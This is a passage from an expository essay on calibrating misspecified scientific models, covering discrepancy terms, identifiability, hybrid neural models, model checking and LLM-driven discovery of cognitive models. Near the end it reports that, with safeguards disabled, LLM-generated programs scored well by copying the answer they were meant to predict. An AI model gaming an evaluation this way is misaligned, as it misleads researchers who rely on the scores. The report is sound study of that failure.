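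The reply doesn't help when the goal is *learning a physical constant*, because 0.565 is not the true value. O'Hagan distinguishes physical parameters from *tuning parameters*, which people adjust only to make a model fit, with no interest in their true values. If β is a tuning parameter, 0.565 is a good value. But suppose an engineer reads it as the machine's efficiency without friction and uses it to decide whether better lubrication is worth the money. At an effort of 4, the machine produces 2.17 units of work and would produce 2.60 without friction, so friction removes 0.43 units. The engineer would calculate the loss as 2.26 − 2.17 = 0.09 units and probably leave the machine as it is.

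An experiment designed for this purpose would do better. Someone who knows that the losses vanish at small efforts can restrict the tests to efforts between 0.1 and 0.5, where the pseudo-true value is 0.638. The estimate would be less precise, because small efforts produce little work while the noise stays the same. With 91 readings its standard deviation would be about 0.08, and reducing that to 0.01 would take more than 5,000 readings.

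## Adding a correction term for what the class leaves out

An investigator who knows that every member of a class is false can add a term for whatever the class leaves out. In 2001, Kennedy and O'Hagan, in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, proposed a general way to do this for computer simulations:

observation = f(x, θ) + δ(x) + noise

Here f is the model, x is the input and θ are the parameters. δ is the *model discrepancy*, the gap between the system and the model when the parameters have their true values. For the machine with friction, f is the straight line βx with a true β of 0.65, and δ is the work lost to friction. δ is zero at zero effort and −0.43 at an effort of 4. The investigator has to estimate this curve together with β.

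Smyl (2025), in *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation*, calls a correction term an explicit treatment of model error. Implicit treatments leave the equations unchanged and increase the assumed noise. Noise is a poor description of friction because friction depends consistently on effort. It takes 0.43 units of work every time the effort is 4, and nearly as much when the effort is 3.9.

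### A probability distribution over curves

To estimate δ by Bayes' rule, the investigator needs a prior over whole curves, usually a *Gaussian process*. Collins, Huerta and colleagues (2026) define it in *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* as a distribution over curves whose heights at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. The investigator chooses an average curve, often zero everywhere, and a rule for how strongly the heights at any two inputs vary together.

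A common rule sets the correlation between the corrections at two inputs to exp(−d²/ℓ²), where d is the distance between the inputs and ℓ is a length scale. With ℓ = 2, the corrections at efforts of 1 and 1.5 have a correlation of 0.94, so a reading at one helps predict the other. At efforts of 4 and 8, the correlation is only 0.02. The fitted curve therefore follows the data near the observed inputs and gradually returns to the prior average farther away.

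With this prior, the investigator expects the correction to be smooth, of a certain typical size, and as likely to be positive as negative, without committing to any formula for friction.

### Why the data cannot divide the total

Take any value of β, true or false. Subtract βx from the real curve and call the remainder δ(x). The model plus this correction then equals the real curve exactly. The following table gives the corrections that four values of β require:

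| β | Correction at effort 1 | At effort 2 | At effort 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | +0.12 | +0.18 | +0.17 |
| 0.565 | +0.05 | +0.05 | −0.09 |
| 0.650 | −0.03 | −0.12 | −0.43 |
| 0.800 | −0.18 | −0.42 | −1.03 |

Every row gives the same total work at every effort, so no reading can distinguish between the rows. With unlimited data, the investigator would learn the total βx + δ(x) exactly within the tested range but still not know β. This is structural non-identifiability, as with the gas heater, except that the ambiguity comes from the term meant to repair the model.

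Bayes' rule still returns an answer, because the prior makes some corrections more probable than others. A simplified case shows how much the answer depends on the prior. Suppose the real curve were a straight line with slope 0.565, and the correction could only be a multiple of the effort, δ(x) = d·x. The data then determine only the sum, β + d = 0.565. If the investigator has no prior opinion about β and expects d to be zero, give or take 0.05, the result is β = 0.565, give or take 0.05. A million more readings would not change either number. An investigator who expected d to be −0.085 would get β = 0.65 from the same data.

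In *An Introduction to the Calibration of Computer Models*, Wilkinson and Lanyon (2023) point out that people often make these prior assumptions without noticing. Their rule of thumb is that a discrepancy term can correct a model's predictions, but correcting inferences about its parameters is much harder.

### The machine with a correction

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan refitted the model of the machine with a zero-mean Gaussian process as the correction term. The predictions were then right within the range of the data. O'Hagan shows that with more readings, the predictions at an effort of 1.5 also improve, whereas the uncorrected line's uncertainty only narrowed around a wrong value.

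The estimate of β improved much less. The correction represented the uncertainty about β more honestly but didn't make the experiment more informative. The distribution for β became far wider and no longer narrowed around a wrong value as readings accumulated, but it still missed 0.65. Extrapolation from tests at efforts up to 4 was acceptable at 6 and got worse further out, and extra readings below 4 didn't help.

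Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan then built what an engineer would know about friction into the prior. They required the correction to have zero value and zero slope at zero effort, and to be decreasing at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5. With this prior, the fit recovered the true β.

These conditions are powerful because they tie β to the slope of the real curve. If the correction has no slope at the origin, β must equal the real curve's slope there, so perfect data would leave only one value. If the correction must be falling at 0.5, β must exceed the real curve's slope there, which is 0.619. This second condition alone excludes 0.565 and 0.605, the pseudo-true values from the two experiments that began at small efforts.

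However, none of the conditions covers efforts above 1.5. If the correction fades to zero far beyond the data, the predictions there approach the line with the true β, which was even less accurate at an effort of 20 than the uncorrected line. O'Hagan warns that extrapolation needs even better prior knowledge than estimating the parameter, because the investigator must know how the discrepancy behaves where nobody has measured it.

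Sometimes that knowledge comes from a better model. Smyl describes a method by Kaipio, Somersalo and others for simulations that are too slow to run at full detail. They run the detailed and simplified models side by side on many trial inputs, then use the average and spread of the differences to describe the simplified model's error. In medical imaging, this allowed coarser simulations without losing accuracy. But the method measures only the difference between the two models, so it can't correct for what both leave out.

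### What each remedy assumes

Investigators often know less about the discrepancy than O'Hagan knew about friction, so statisticians have looked for general conditions that make the answer unique. The machine is a convenient example for comparing these conditions.

*Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model* (2017) reports that Tuo and Wu had shown that the original method may give unreasonable estimates. They instead define the target as the parameter value that minimises the squared gap between the model and reality, integrated over the range of inputs. This is the pseudo-true value, and it is unique under mild conditions. For efforts from 0 to 4, it is 0.565.

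Plumlee kept the Gaussian process but required the correction to be *orthogonal* to the effect of changing the parameter. In the machine, raising β adds a multiple of x to the output, so x·δ(x) must integrate to zero. The correction then has no component that a change in β could have produced. This prevents the two terms from accounting for the same part of the output, but it does so by assigning all of that part to β, and the estimate of β is again 0.565. The real correction violates the condition because it is negative at every effort above zero.

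Li and Xiong (2022), in *Physical Parameter Calibration*, aim at the true physical value. Their *discrepancy decomposition* treats the gap between the system and the model as a function of the parameter value θ that someone enters into the model:

δ(x, θ) = α(x) + b(x)·(θ − θ₀)

The first part, α, is the *intrinsic discrepancy*, which remains even at the true value θ₀. The second part is the *parametric discrepancy*, which comes from using a wrong value of θ. Li and Xiong prove that θ₀ is identifiable if the investigator fixes the average of α in advance, but not if that average is left open. They set the average to zero by default, but for a ball falling through air they choose a positive constant to allow for air resistance.

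With the default, the machine's β comes out at 0.575. To get 0.65, the investigator would have to know beforehand that friction takes an average of 0.15 units of work over the range. Li and Xiong also allow the average to be set to zero over only the inputs where the model is thought to be most accurate. Using efforts from 0 to 0.5 for this gives a β of 0.639.

| Added assumption | β from perfect data on efforts 0 to 4 |
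|---|---|
| The target is the best-fitting value (Tuo and Wu) | 0.565 |
| The correction is orthogonal to x (Plumlee) | 0.565 |
| The correction averages zero over efforts 0 to 4 (Li and Xiong's default) | 0.575 |
| The correction averages zero over efforts 0 to 0.5 (Li and Xiong) | 0.639 |
| The correction has zero slope at zero effort (Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan) | 0.650 |

Each of the five assumptions makes the answer unique, but the accurate answers come from those that use a fact about friction. Li and Xiong remark that different constraints define the parameter differently, and that the constraint an investigator picks may not define the physical value.

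### Mirrors for making chips

Xiong and a different Li released a Bayesian version of the decomposition in November 2026. *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation* (Li and Xiong, 2026) adds to the discrepancy a third part that grows with the square of the distance between θ and θ₀. This part matters when the model's output is a strongly curved function of its parameters, which the two-part formula cannot represent.

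In their first simulated example, the true value is 2.5. With 61 readings, the typical error was 0.54 for Kennedy and O'Hagan's method, 0.80 for Tuo and Wu's target, 0.03 for the two-part decomposition and 0.01 for the new version. But both decompositions assumed that the intrinsic discrepancy averages zero, which is true in this example.

In another example, Li and Xiong deliberately fixed the average at a false value. The two-part estimate was then off by about 0.64 and the new one by less than 0.01. The new estimate's accuracy seems almost too good, because a different average ought to define a different parameter. In all five simulated examples, the true value lies exactly in the middle of the range that the prior allows. A method that merely pulled estimates towards the middle would also have done well, so it would be useful to repeat the tests with the true value near one end.

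The real application doesn't have this problem, though it has others. Machines that print advanced computer chips use extreme ultraviolet light, directed by mirrors made of many thin layers. Heat makes the layers mix, which reduces how much light the mirrors reflect. The model's two unknown parameters are how well a barrier layer blocks the mixing and how sensitive the mixing is to temperature. The model omits several known effects, such as uneven layers and sudden changes as stress is released.

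Li and Xiong had 100 measurements of mirrors heated to between 250 and 500 degrees. They fitted each method to the measurements at 400 degrees or below, then used it to predict the rest. In the model, an undamaged mirror has a reflectance of 0.68.

| Method | Typical error in reflectance | Readings inside the 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Kennedy and O'Hagan | 0.030 | 97.5% |
| Plumlee | 0.023 | 60% |
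| Bayesian method built on Tuo and Wu's target | 0.113 | 0% |
| Two-part decomposition, Bayesian | 0.028 | 100% |
| Three-part decomposition | 0.011 | 100% |

The two methods with the worst coverage both gave narrow, stable-looking distributions for the parameters. Kennedy and O'Hagan's method gave nearly flat distributions, and its prediction intervals had much better coverage.

The new method clearly extrapolated best here. Nobody can measure the true parameters directly, so we don't know whether the method also found them. Li and Xiong treat the good extrapolation as indirect evidence that it did. That inference is reasonable but weak, because a model with the machine's true constant extrapolates worse than one with a false constant. The lithography company that supplied the data required the raw figures to be modified before publication, which makes the result harder for others to check.

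### A neural network in place of the missing part

Kennedy and O'Hagan add their correction to the model's output. A newer approach adds it to the model's equations, using a neural network for a term that the investigator cannot write down. For instance, if the equation for a heated room lacked a term for draughts, a network could learn the missing heat flow from the temperatures while the same fit estimated R and C.

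Loman and Baker (2025), in *Functional and parametric identifiability for universal differential equations*, give a very simple case in which this goes wrong. A substance X promotes its own production at an unknown rate A(X) and decays at a rate d:

dX/dt = A(X) − d·X

Suppose that the true value of d is 1 and that at X = 2 the true production rate is 1.2. The amount then changes at 1.2 − 2 = −0.8. If the fit gives d = 1.5 instead, the decay term becomes −3, but the total is still −0.8 if the network has learned a production rate of 2.2. The same is true at every X if the network adds 0.5·X to the true production curve. Even perfect data would therefore determine only the sum of the production and decay terms, not each term separately.

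In *Deep Grey-Box Modeling With Adaptive Data-Driven Models*, Takeishi and Kalousis (2022) prove the general result that every value of the physical parameters can fit the training data almost equally well if the network is flexible enough for the combined model to fit any curve whatever those parameters are. The physics may then contribute nothing to the fit. This risk is smaller when the physics is applied last, as when a network supplies only the value of R to the heat equation, because the network can then affect the prediction only through the equation.

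The usual defence is regularisation. Common penalties are the size of the network's output, which leaves as much as possible to be explained by the physics, and the correlation between the outputs of the two parts. For the friction machine, with a network as the correction and a perfect fit, the first penalty again gives β = 0.565. The second is zero both at 0.565 and at β = 0, where the network produces the whole output. A penalty can therefore keep the physics in use without making its parameters correct.

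Takeishi and Kalousis suggest postponing the choice of parameter values rather than recommending a particular penalty. They give the physical parameters to the network as extra inputs and train it to fit the data well at every plausible value. The investigator can then plot the penalty against the parameters without retraining. If the plot is flat in some direction, the penalty gives no real basis for choosing a value along it, and the investigator should not interpret that parameter. This resembles profile likelihood, with the penalty on the vertical axis in place of the error. The plots are easy to read for one or two parameters and manageable up to about 20, but larger models remain an open problem.

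### How much a network costs

Known facts about the missing function can narrow it down more than a generic penalty can. In the example of the self-promoting substance, Loman and Baker show that if production must level off at high X, the extra 0.5·X is impossible and both A and d become identifiable. If the only requirement is that production never falls as X rises, the data still allow any decay rate at or above the true one.

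They then used simulated data from several biological models to measure the practical downside of using a network. For each model, they computed profile likelihoods for the physical parameters. They also collected independent fits, generally 100 to 200 per model, to see whether the networks had learned the same function. Agreement among the fits is encouraging but not conclusive, because the search might miss other functions that fit equally well.

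The harm from replacing a known formula with a network varied greatly between models. In a model of two substances that promote each other, the replacement made little difference to the estimates, and measuring both substances mattered far more than knowing the formula. In a model of an insect population, where the network represented the death rate of larvae, the parameter estimate, the learned function and the predictions all became much worse.

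Constraints helped most in a chain of four substances, each of which slows production of the next, with only the last one measured. A network whose output was required only to be positive predicted the other three badly. When Loman and Baker required the output to fall steadily between known limits, they could narrow down the decay rate more than with the correct formula and unknown constants. This comparison somewhat favors the network, because the formula was fitted without those limits.

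A network can also represent an unknown link between the hidden state and the measurements, such as the response of an uncalibrated sensor. Loman, Browning and Baker (2026), in *Structural functional identifiability of unknown differential equation observation maps*, prove when data can and cannot determine such a link, and give an algebraic method for checking. Data can fail to determine the link, for example, when a quantity decays exponentially, because its square also decays exponentially, at twice the rate. An investigator who knows nothing about the sensor's response cannot tell whether it responds to the quantity or to its square, and so cannot determine the decay rate.

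Other studies concentrate on forecasting. Singh, Lavda and colleagues (2026), in *Variational Grey-Box Dynamics Matching*, treat the physical parameters as hidden variables with a prior based on physical knowledge, and train a network to infer them from a stretch of recorded behaviour. In one test, the known equations describe an electrical circuit without its resistance, and a second network has to supply the rest. The models had to forecast three or four times further ahead than in training. Mean squared errors in three of the tests were:

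| System | New hybrid | Older hybrid | Best black-box model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damped pendulum | 0.0028 | 0.0042 | 0.0035 |
| Electrical circuit | 0.023 | 0.029 | 0.026 |
| Lorenz system (chaotic) | 0.47 | 1.31 | 0.99 |

The new hybrid had the lowest error on all three systems, and it was also clearly more accurate than the black-box models when training sets were small. But the older hybrid had higher error than the best black-box model on all three, so including some physics doesn't guarantee better forecasts.

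The best argument for hybrids is that a model with a wrong formula can fit the data closely and still give wrong parameter values. Loman and Baker simulated an epidemic in which new infections did not rise in proportion to the number of infected people, then fitted four models to the infection counts alone. All four matched the counts closely. The model with the standard proportional formula gave a narrow interval for the recovery rate, centred on a wrong value, and overestimated the size of the outbreak. The hybrid's interval was consistent with the true rate and hardly wider than that of a model with the correct formula. The hybrid succeeded because Loman and Baker had put its network in the infection term, where the error was. If the recovery rate had instead changed during the epidemic, the hybrid would still have assumed a constant one.

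## How a model class can be tested, and what the tests miss

Fitting returns the best member of a model class, however bad that member is, so it doesn't test the class. To test the class, an investigator has to compare the fitted model with something the fit did not force it to match.

### Errors, fresh data, simulations and new conditions

The simplest test is to examine the *residuals*, the differences between the readings and the model's predictions. If the class leaves something out, the residuals may show a pattern. In the room whose insulation got wet halfway through the record, the fitted model predicted 1 K too little in the first half and 1 K too much in the second. These errors average zero, so checking the average would not detect them, but counting sign changes can. If there are 100 steady-state readings and the thermometer adds independent noise of about 1 K, the residual would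 change sign about 50 times under a correct model, give or take 5. With the wet insulation, it changes sign only about 27 times.

*Held-out data*, which the investigator leaves out of the fit, mainly show whether the parameters have adapted to noise. They show much less about false structure if they come from the same conditions as the data used in the fit. In the sunlit room, for example, the wrong resistance would pass this test as long as sunlight and heater output kept rising and falling together.

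An investigator can also use the fitted model to *simulate data* and ask whether the real record looks like one of the simulated ones. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, recommend a version called a posterior predictive check. The investigator draws parameter values from the posterior distribution, simulates a data set of the same size as the real one, and repeats this many times. The next step is to choose a summary T of the data and calculate

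p = Pr(T(simulated) > T(real))

where large values of T indicate a poor fit. A very small p means that the model would hardly ever produce data as extreme as the real data.

The result depends heavily on T. If T measures how rarely the residuals change sign, fewer than 1 in 100,000 simulated records will look as bad as the one from the leaking room. If T is the overall size of the residuals, the model passes easily, because the fit set the noise level to match that size. Gelman and Shalizi, borrowing a term from the philosopher Deborah Mayo, call a test *severe* if it would probably have detected an error had there been one. Passing a test is strong evidence for a model only if the test is severe.

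New operating conditions are usually the most severe test of a model's structure. A false model class often fits the data because two influences happened to vary together, and changing the conditions can separate them. But investigators can't always change the conditions, and they tend to try only the changes they already suspect will matter.

### Using process noise to find the faulty equation

These tests can show that a model is wrong without showing where. Kristensen, Madsen and Jørgensen (2003), in *Stochastic Grey-Box Modelling as a Tool for Improving the Quality*, propose a way to locate the fault. They give every equation its own process-noise term and estimate the size of each term. A large term means that the variable moves in ways its equation doesn't account for. Kristensen and colleagues treat this as evidence that the equation is wrong, though other modellers might attribute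 it to chance.

Their example is a simulated tank of microbes, which they fed at a rate that varied according to a plan. X is the concentration of microbes, S is the concentration of food and V is the volume of liquid:

dX = (μ·X − F·X/V)·dt + σ₁·dω₁

dS = (−μ·X/Y + F·(S₀ − S)/V)·dt + σ₂·dω₂

dV = F·dt + σ₃·dω₃

Here μ is the growth rate, F is the feeding rate, Y is the amount of microbes that a unit of food produces, and S₀ is the concentration of food in the feed. The ω's are random walks, and the σ's set how strongly they disturb each variable.

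In the simulated tank, the growth rate depends on the food. It peaks at about 0.80 when S is 0.245 and falls to 0.40 when S is 3, because too much food slows the microbes down. Kristensen and colleagues pretended not to know this and fitted a constant μ to one batch of 101 readings. When they simulated a second batch with the fitted model, it did very badly. The noise estimates showed why:

| Process noise in | Constant growth rate | Growth rate free to drift | Growth rate depends on food |
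|---|---|---|---|
| Microbes | 0.18 (significant) | about 0 | about 0 |
| Food | 0.22 (significant) | about 0 | about 0 |
| Volume | 0.03 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Growth rate | – | 0.12 (significant) | – |

In the first fit, there was significant noise in the equations for both microbes and food. A wrong value of Y would disturb only the food equation, and an error in F should disturb the volume equation too. The growth rate, μ, appears only in the microbe and food equations, so Kristensen and colleagues suspected that it was modelled wrongly. To check, they turned μ into a hidden variable that could drift at random, and all the significant noise moved into μ.

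They then estimated μ at every reading and plotted it against the other variables. It depended strongly on the food but not on the concentration of microbes, and the curve suggested a standard formula from microbiology. With that formula, no equation needed significant noise. The estimates of the three constants were 1.03, 0.038 and 0.54, against true values of 1, 0.03 and 0.5, and the model simulated the second batch well.

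This example is favourable because the fault was in one term, the right formula was already in the textbooks, and all three variables were measurable. The method also works only if the error leaves some unexplained movement. The sunlight in the heated room leaves none, because the wrong resistance fully accounts for its effect.

### Duhem's problem

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone. A prediction follows from many assumptions together, including some about the instruments, so a failed prediction shows only that at least one of the assumptions is false.

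Suppose, in the microbe example, that warmth speeds up growth and that the tank cooled whenever the food became more concentrated. A drifting growth rate would again absorb all the noise, and the plot of μ against food would again show a clear curve, although temperature was the cause. Kristensen and colleagues use physical insight to choose what to suspect, and they assumed without testing that growth didn't depend on the volume or the feeding rate. These judgements are sensible, but they didn't come from the noise estimates.

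An investigator can narrow the list of possible causes by changing one at a time, for instance by running a batch at a fixed temperature. This works only for causes that somebody has thought of.

### Can a wider prior do the checking?

Some Bayesians think a separate procedure for checking models is unnecessary. The statistician Mark Schervish, quoted by Gelman and Shalizi, argued in 1995 that anyone willing to consider models outside the current class should add them to it and compute the posterior over the larger class. Bayes' rule would then shift probability to the new models if the data favoured them. On this view, the investigator who considered only two possible biases for a fair coin, 0.4 and 0.6, had too narrow a prior.

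Gelman and Shalizi reply that nobody can write down a prior wide enough, because researchers always find other specifications that they had missed and can't dismiss. Adding a catch-all hypothesis, "none of the above", doesn't help much, because Bayes' rule requires the probability of the data under each hypothesis, and a hypothesis with no content doesn't provide one. They conclude that model checking happens outside Bayesian updating. A scientist uses Bayes' rule to work out what a model implies, then compares those implications with the data, and may reject the model without having a replacement.

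Gelman and his co-workers had modelled American voting on the assumption that income had the same effect on votes in every state. Graphs of the survey data against the fitted curves showed that this was false. When they let the effect vary by state, they found that rich and poor voters differed much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They did all this without calculating the probability that either model was true.

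In the coin example, widening the prior fixes one problem but leaves another. If the investigator allows every bias from 0 to 1, the posterior for a fair coin settles on 0.5, and the original problem disappears. But if the tosses strictly alternate between heads and tails, the posterior settles on 0.5 just as tightly, because every model in the wider class still treats tosses as independent. Counting the switches gives 99 in 100 tosses, when a fair coin would give about 50. The investigator can now widen the class again to include dependence between tosses, but the reason to do so came from the check, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine how much prior probability to give a model invented after seeing the data.

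Gelman and Shalizi seem right about this, although the two sides are closer in practice than in principle. After a failed check, Gelman and Shalizi usually build a larger model that contains the old one, much as Schervish advised. Someone who decides to count switches probably suspects that the tosses depend on each other, so the choice of T informally brings in an alternative. Neither approach protects against an error nobody has imagined.

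### Habits and plans in the two-step task

Psychologists have met all these difficulties in a popular experiment on human learning. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, had 17 people make 201 pairs of choices each. A person first picked one of two Tibetan characters. Each character led to its own coloured screen 70% of the time and to the other character's screen 30% of the time. On that screen, the person chose between two options that paid money with different probabilities. These probabilities drifted slowly, so there was always something to learn.

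The design is meant to separate two strategies. A *habitual* learner repeats a first choice that led to a reward, however the reward came about. A *planner* uses knowledge of the task. If a character led to the unusual screen and the person won money there, a planner will tend to switch to the other character, because it leads to that screen more often. (The literature calls the strategies model-free and model-based, where the model is the person's own picture of the task.)

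The usual model class mixes the two. It gives each first choice a the value

Q(a) = w·Q_plan(a) + (1 − w)·Q_habit(a)

and makes choices with higher values more probable. Q_plan averages the best available option on each screen, weighted by how often a leads there, and Q_habit changes with the rewards that followed a. The parameter w runs from 0 for pure habit to 1 for pure planning. In the original experiment its median was 0.39, which looks like a mixture.

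The class assumes that the planning half has a correct picture of the task. Feher da Silva and Hare (2020) showed what can happen when it doesn't, in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*. They had set out to study habits, but as they recount in a blog post, *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, participants sometimes responded to rewards in the opposite direction from what the researchers expected, which neither strategy could explain. They concluded that people had misunderstood the task.

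To see what misunderstanding would look like, they simulated pure planners with odd ideas and described the simulations in a 2018 conference poster with the same title as the blog post. One kind of planner believed that a particular first character was unlucky and halved the value of whatever came next. Another kind learned more from usual transitions (learning rate 0.8) than from unusual ones (0.2). Both the mixture model and the standard regression misclassified these planners as partly habitual.

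A small calculation shows why. Suppose each screen has a single option that the planner values at 0.5, and a reward counts as 1 and no reward as 0. The table shows the estimated value of repeating the first choice minus that of switching, after one trial. The habitual learner and the accurate planner both have a learning rate of 0.5.

| Last trial | Habitual learner | Accurate planner | Lopsided planner |
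|---|---|---|---|
| Usual screen, reward | +0.25 | +0.10 | +0.16 |
| Unusual screen, reward | +0.25 | −0.10 | −0.04 |
| Usual screen, no reward | −0.25 | −0.10 | −0.16 |
| Unusual screen, no reward | −0.25 | +0.10 | +0.04 |
| Average effect of reward | +0.50 | 0 | +0.12 |

Researchers take an average effect of reward as a sign of habit. The lopsided planner shows this effect even though it has no habits. In the mixture model, only the parameter w can produce the effect, so fitting the model lowers w.

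### What better instructions changed

Feher da Silva and Hare then rewrote the instructions as a story in which the unusual transitions had physical causes. People flew on magic carpets in one version and travelled by spaceship in the other. Both versions kept the payoffs and the 70% rule of the original task. *The influence of aerobic exercise on model-based decision making in women*, which reused the carpet version, describes a tutorial, a seven-question quiz and 25 practice trials. The median w was 0.76 for the carpets and 0.79 for the spaceships, compared with 0.27 in an earlier replication of the original task with 206 people.

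The spaceship version also allowed a more direct test, because different first-stage symbols could have the same meaning. A habit should be tied to the particular symbol that was rewarded, but the effect of a reward carried over about equally to other symbols with the same meaning. Feher da Silva and Hare also ran the kind of check that Gelman and Shalizi recommend. They simulated data from the best-fitting mixture models and looked at how choices depended on the previous four trials. The simulated pattern differed substantially from the real one.

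The failure doesn't show that people have no habits in this task. In a preregistered replication, researchers at the Autonomous University of Madrid gave the same carpet instructions to 59 people and again found a mixture. The average w was lower than in the first carpet experiment by 0.09 to 0.41 (a 95% confidence interval), and leaving out everyone who failed a question about the rules made no meaningful difference. These people may have had habits, or the questions may not have detected the misunderstandings that matter, since someone can know the 70% rule and still think a character unlucky.

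The opposite error is also possible. In *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) showed by simulation that habitual strategies can look like planning under certain conditions. According to *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results*, even slight changes to the task can alter the pattern that each strategy should produce. So w is easy to estimate, but a researcher can't say what it measures without knowing what the participants believed about the task, which was assumed in advance in the model class.

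### Measuring what a class omits

The Madrid result does not show how much the usual classes miss. One way to find out is to fit a much more flexible model to the same choices and see how much better it predicts them. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, did this for six learning tasks, including versions of the two-step task for rats, mice and people.

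A recurrent network keeps a few numbers in memory, called units, and updates them after every trial. The networks Ji-An and colleagues used often had only one to four units. A conventional model of learning also keeps a few numbers in memory, such as the values of the options, so the two kinds of model can be compared at the same memory size. A psychologist writes the conventional model's updating rule by hand, with 2 to 10 parameters. A network learns its rule from the data, and one with one or two units has 40 to 80 parameters.

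In a comparison of more than 30 models on the animal tasks, the networks predicted held-out choices better than every conventional model with the same number of memory variables. To rule out flexibility alone as the explanation, Ji-An and colleagues simulated learners that followed known conventional rules and fitted both kinds of model to the simulated data. There, the networks predicted only as well as the true model. Their advantage on real animals therefore probably comes from something the animals do that the conventional models omit.

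Because the networks are small, Ji-An and colleagues could plot how each trial changed the memory and look for patterns missing from conventional models. In a task with two options, one monkey's estimate of an unrewarded option drifted towards its estimate of the other option, rather than towards zero as standard models of forgetting assume. A conventional model with this drift added predicted nearly as well as the network. In the two-step task, a reward on the unusual screen left several rats and mice close to indifferent between the first choices, whereas a purely habitual animal would have repeated its choice and a pure planner would have switched. None of the conventional models fitted in the study showed this indifference.

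The improvement in prediction is a minimum estimate of what a class leaves out, because the network may miss things too. In the animal tasks, its inputs were the last action, the state it led to and the reward. If an animal's choices also depended on tiredness, neither kind of model could represent that directly. Ji-An and colleagues mention that the equations inside a network's units also restrict what a very small network can do. The networks needed between 500 and 3,000 trials per subject to outperform the conventional models. People rarely complete that many, so the team first trained a large network on everyone's data and then trained small ones to imitate it for each individual. For one mouse, the same method cut the requirement from 3,000 trials to 350.

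### Letting a program search for the structure

With tiny networks, a person still has to look at the plots and write the improved model. Other methods automate this step. In *sparse regression*, the investigator writes a library of candidate terms, and the regression looks for an equation that uses only a few of them. Suppose q is a learner's estimate of an option's value, r is the reward, and the library contains 1, q, r, q² and q·r. If the learner closes 30% of the gap between estimate and reward after each trial, a successful search will return

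change in q = 0.3·r − 0.3·q

and set the other coefficients to zero. With real subjects nobody can observe q, so SPICE, the system in *Automated Discovery of Sparse and Interpretable Cognitive Equations*, uses recurrent networks to capture the hidden quantities.

The investigator still chooses the library, though no longer the equation. If forgetting depends on how long ago the learner last tried an option, and the library has no term for elapsed time, the regression can't find the right rule. Preferring few terms also assumes that the mechanism is simple when written in the library's terms. Making the library huge creates another problem. Aguirre notes that libraries built from past inputs and outputs can easily contain thousands of terms. Ten past inputs and ten past outputs, multiplied together up to three at a time, give 1,771. Many of these rise and fall together, so the regression can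 pick the wrong ones and still predict well.

Language models can remove the need for a written library. In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) used one to write short programs that predict a subject's choices. Over many rounds, their system scores the programs against the data and returns the better ones to the language model to improve. On data from three species, the resulting programs predicted better than the best models experts had written by hand. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* describes DataDIVER, a newer system that also discovers models automatically.

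The class is enormous because such a search can in principle reach any program, but it tries only a few hundred or thousand, and which ones it tries depends on the language model. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) points out that these methods typically don't train the language model further during the search. They rely on what it can do with the instructions and examples in its prompt. A language model trained on the psychology literature will probably propose learning rates and forgetting long before it proposes an unlucky symbol.

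Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026), in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, give some evidence of how much the starting point matters. Their system, DisCo, generated 200 programs per run, and they started it either from a standard model or from one that merely guesses. The scores below are for people whom the search had not used. They combine prediction error with a penalty for each parameter, so lower is better:

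| Task | Best standard model | Search from a standard model | Search from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step task | 255.2 | 221.3 | 240.5 |
| Learning with reversals | 76.1 | 74.5 | 70.6 |
| Recognising words | 61.8 | 56.0 | 52.0 |

The standard model helped the search greatly in the two-step task, but in the other two tasks the search did better without one. An investigator who ran only one of the searches would not have known whether a standard model helped or hurt.

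The searches also found programs that scored well without describing anyone's mind. DisCo normally rejects programs that break the rules of prediction, and it prunes redundant parameters. When Kwon and colleagues switched off both safeguards in the two-step task, the average score in one condition fell to 158, far better than any result achieved without breaking those rules. Of the programs accepted in that condition, 17.8% gave different answers to the same input and 2.5% used the choice they were supposed to predict. Testing on held-out people doesn't protect against this, because a program that copies the answer does so for new people too.

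In the two-step task, the best program that started from the mixture model kept w and added a gradual decay of all values and a tendency to avoid repeating a first choice that had just gone unrewarded. It also kept the assumption that Feher da Silva and Hare had questioned. The language model's prompt states that the characters lead to their usual screens 70% of the time, and the mixture model plans with these true probabilities. Deleting the prompt's background section hardly changed the scores in a search that started from the habitual model, but scores alone can't show whether the programs represented the task as the participants did.

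Kwon and colleagues support their reading of w by comparing w with outside measures. In several runs, w was lower in older people and higher in people with higher IQ, with correlations of up to 0.19 for IQ. But people with higher IQ may understand the instructions more quickly, so w would also correlate with IQ if a low w reflected confusion about the task rather than habit. Running the search separately on people given the abstract instructions and people given the magic carpet story could help distinguish these explanations.

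## Comparison with black-box inference: does less structure mean fewer assumptions?

Small neural networks have predicted the choices of people and animals better than models that psychologists wrote by hand. Their success can encourage researchers to start every investigation with the most flexible model available. The argument is that a flexible class contains more mechanisms than a grey-box class, so it is less likely to exclude the true one and its conclusions are safer.

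### Breiman's two cultures

The statistician Leo Breiman made the best-known case for flexible models in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001). He wrote that most statisticians assume the data come from a particular random process, such as a linear equation plus noise, then estimate its parameters and draw conclusions about nature. Breiman objected that these conclusions describe the model's mechanism, which may be a poor imitation of nature's. He preferred to treat the mechanism as unknown and choose the algorithm that predicts new data most accurately.

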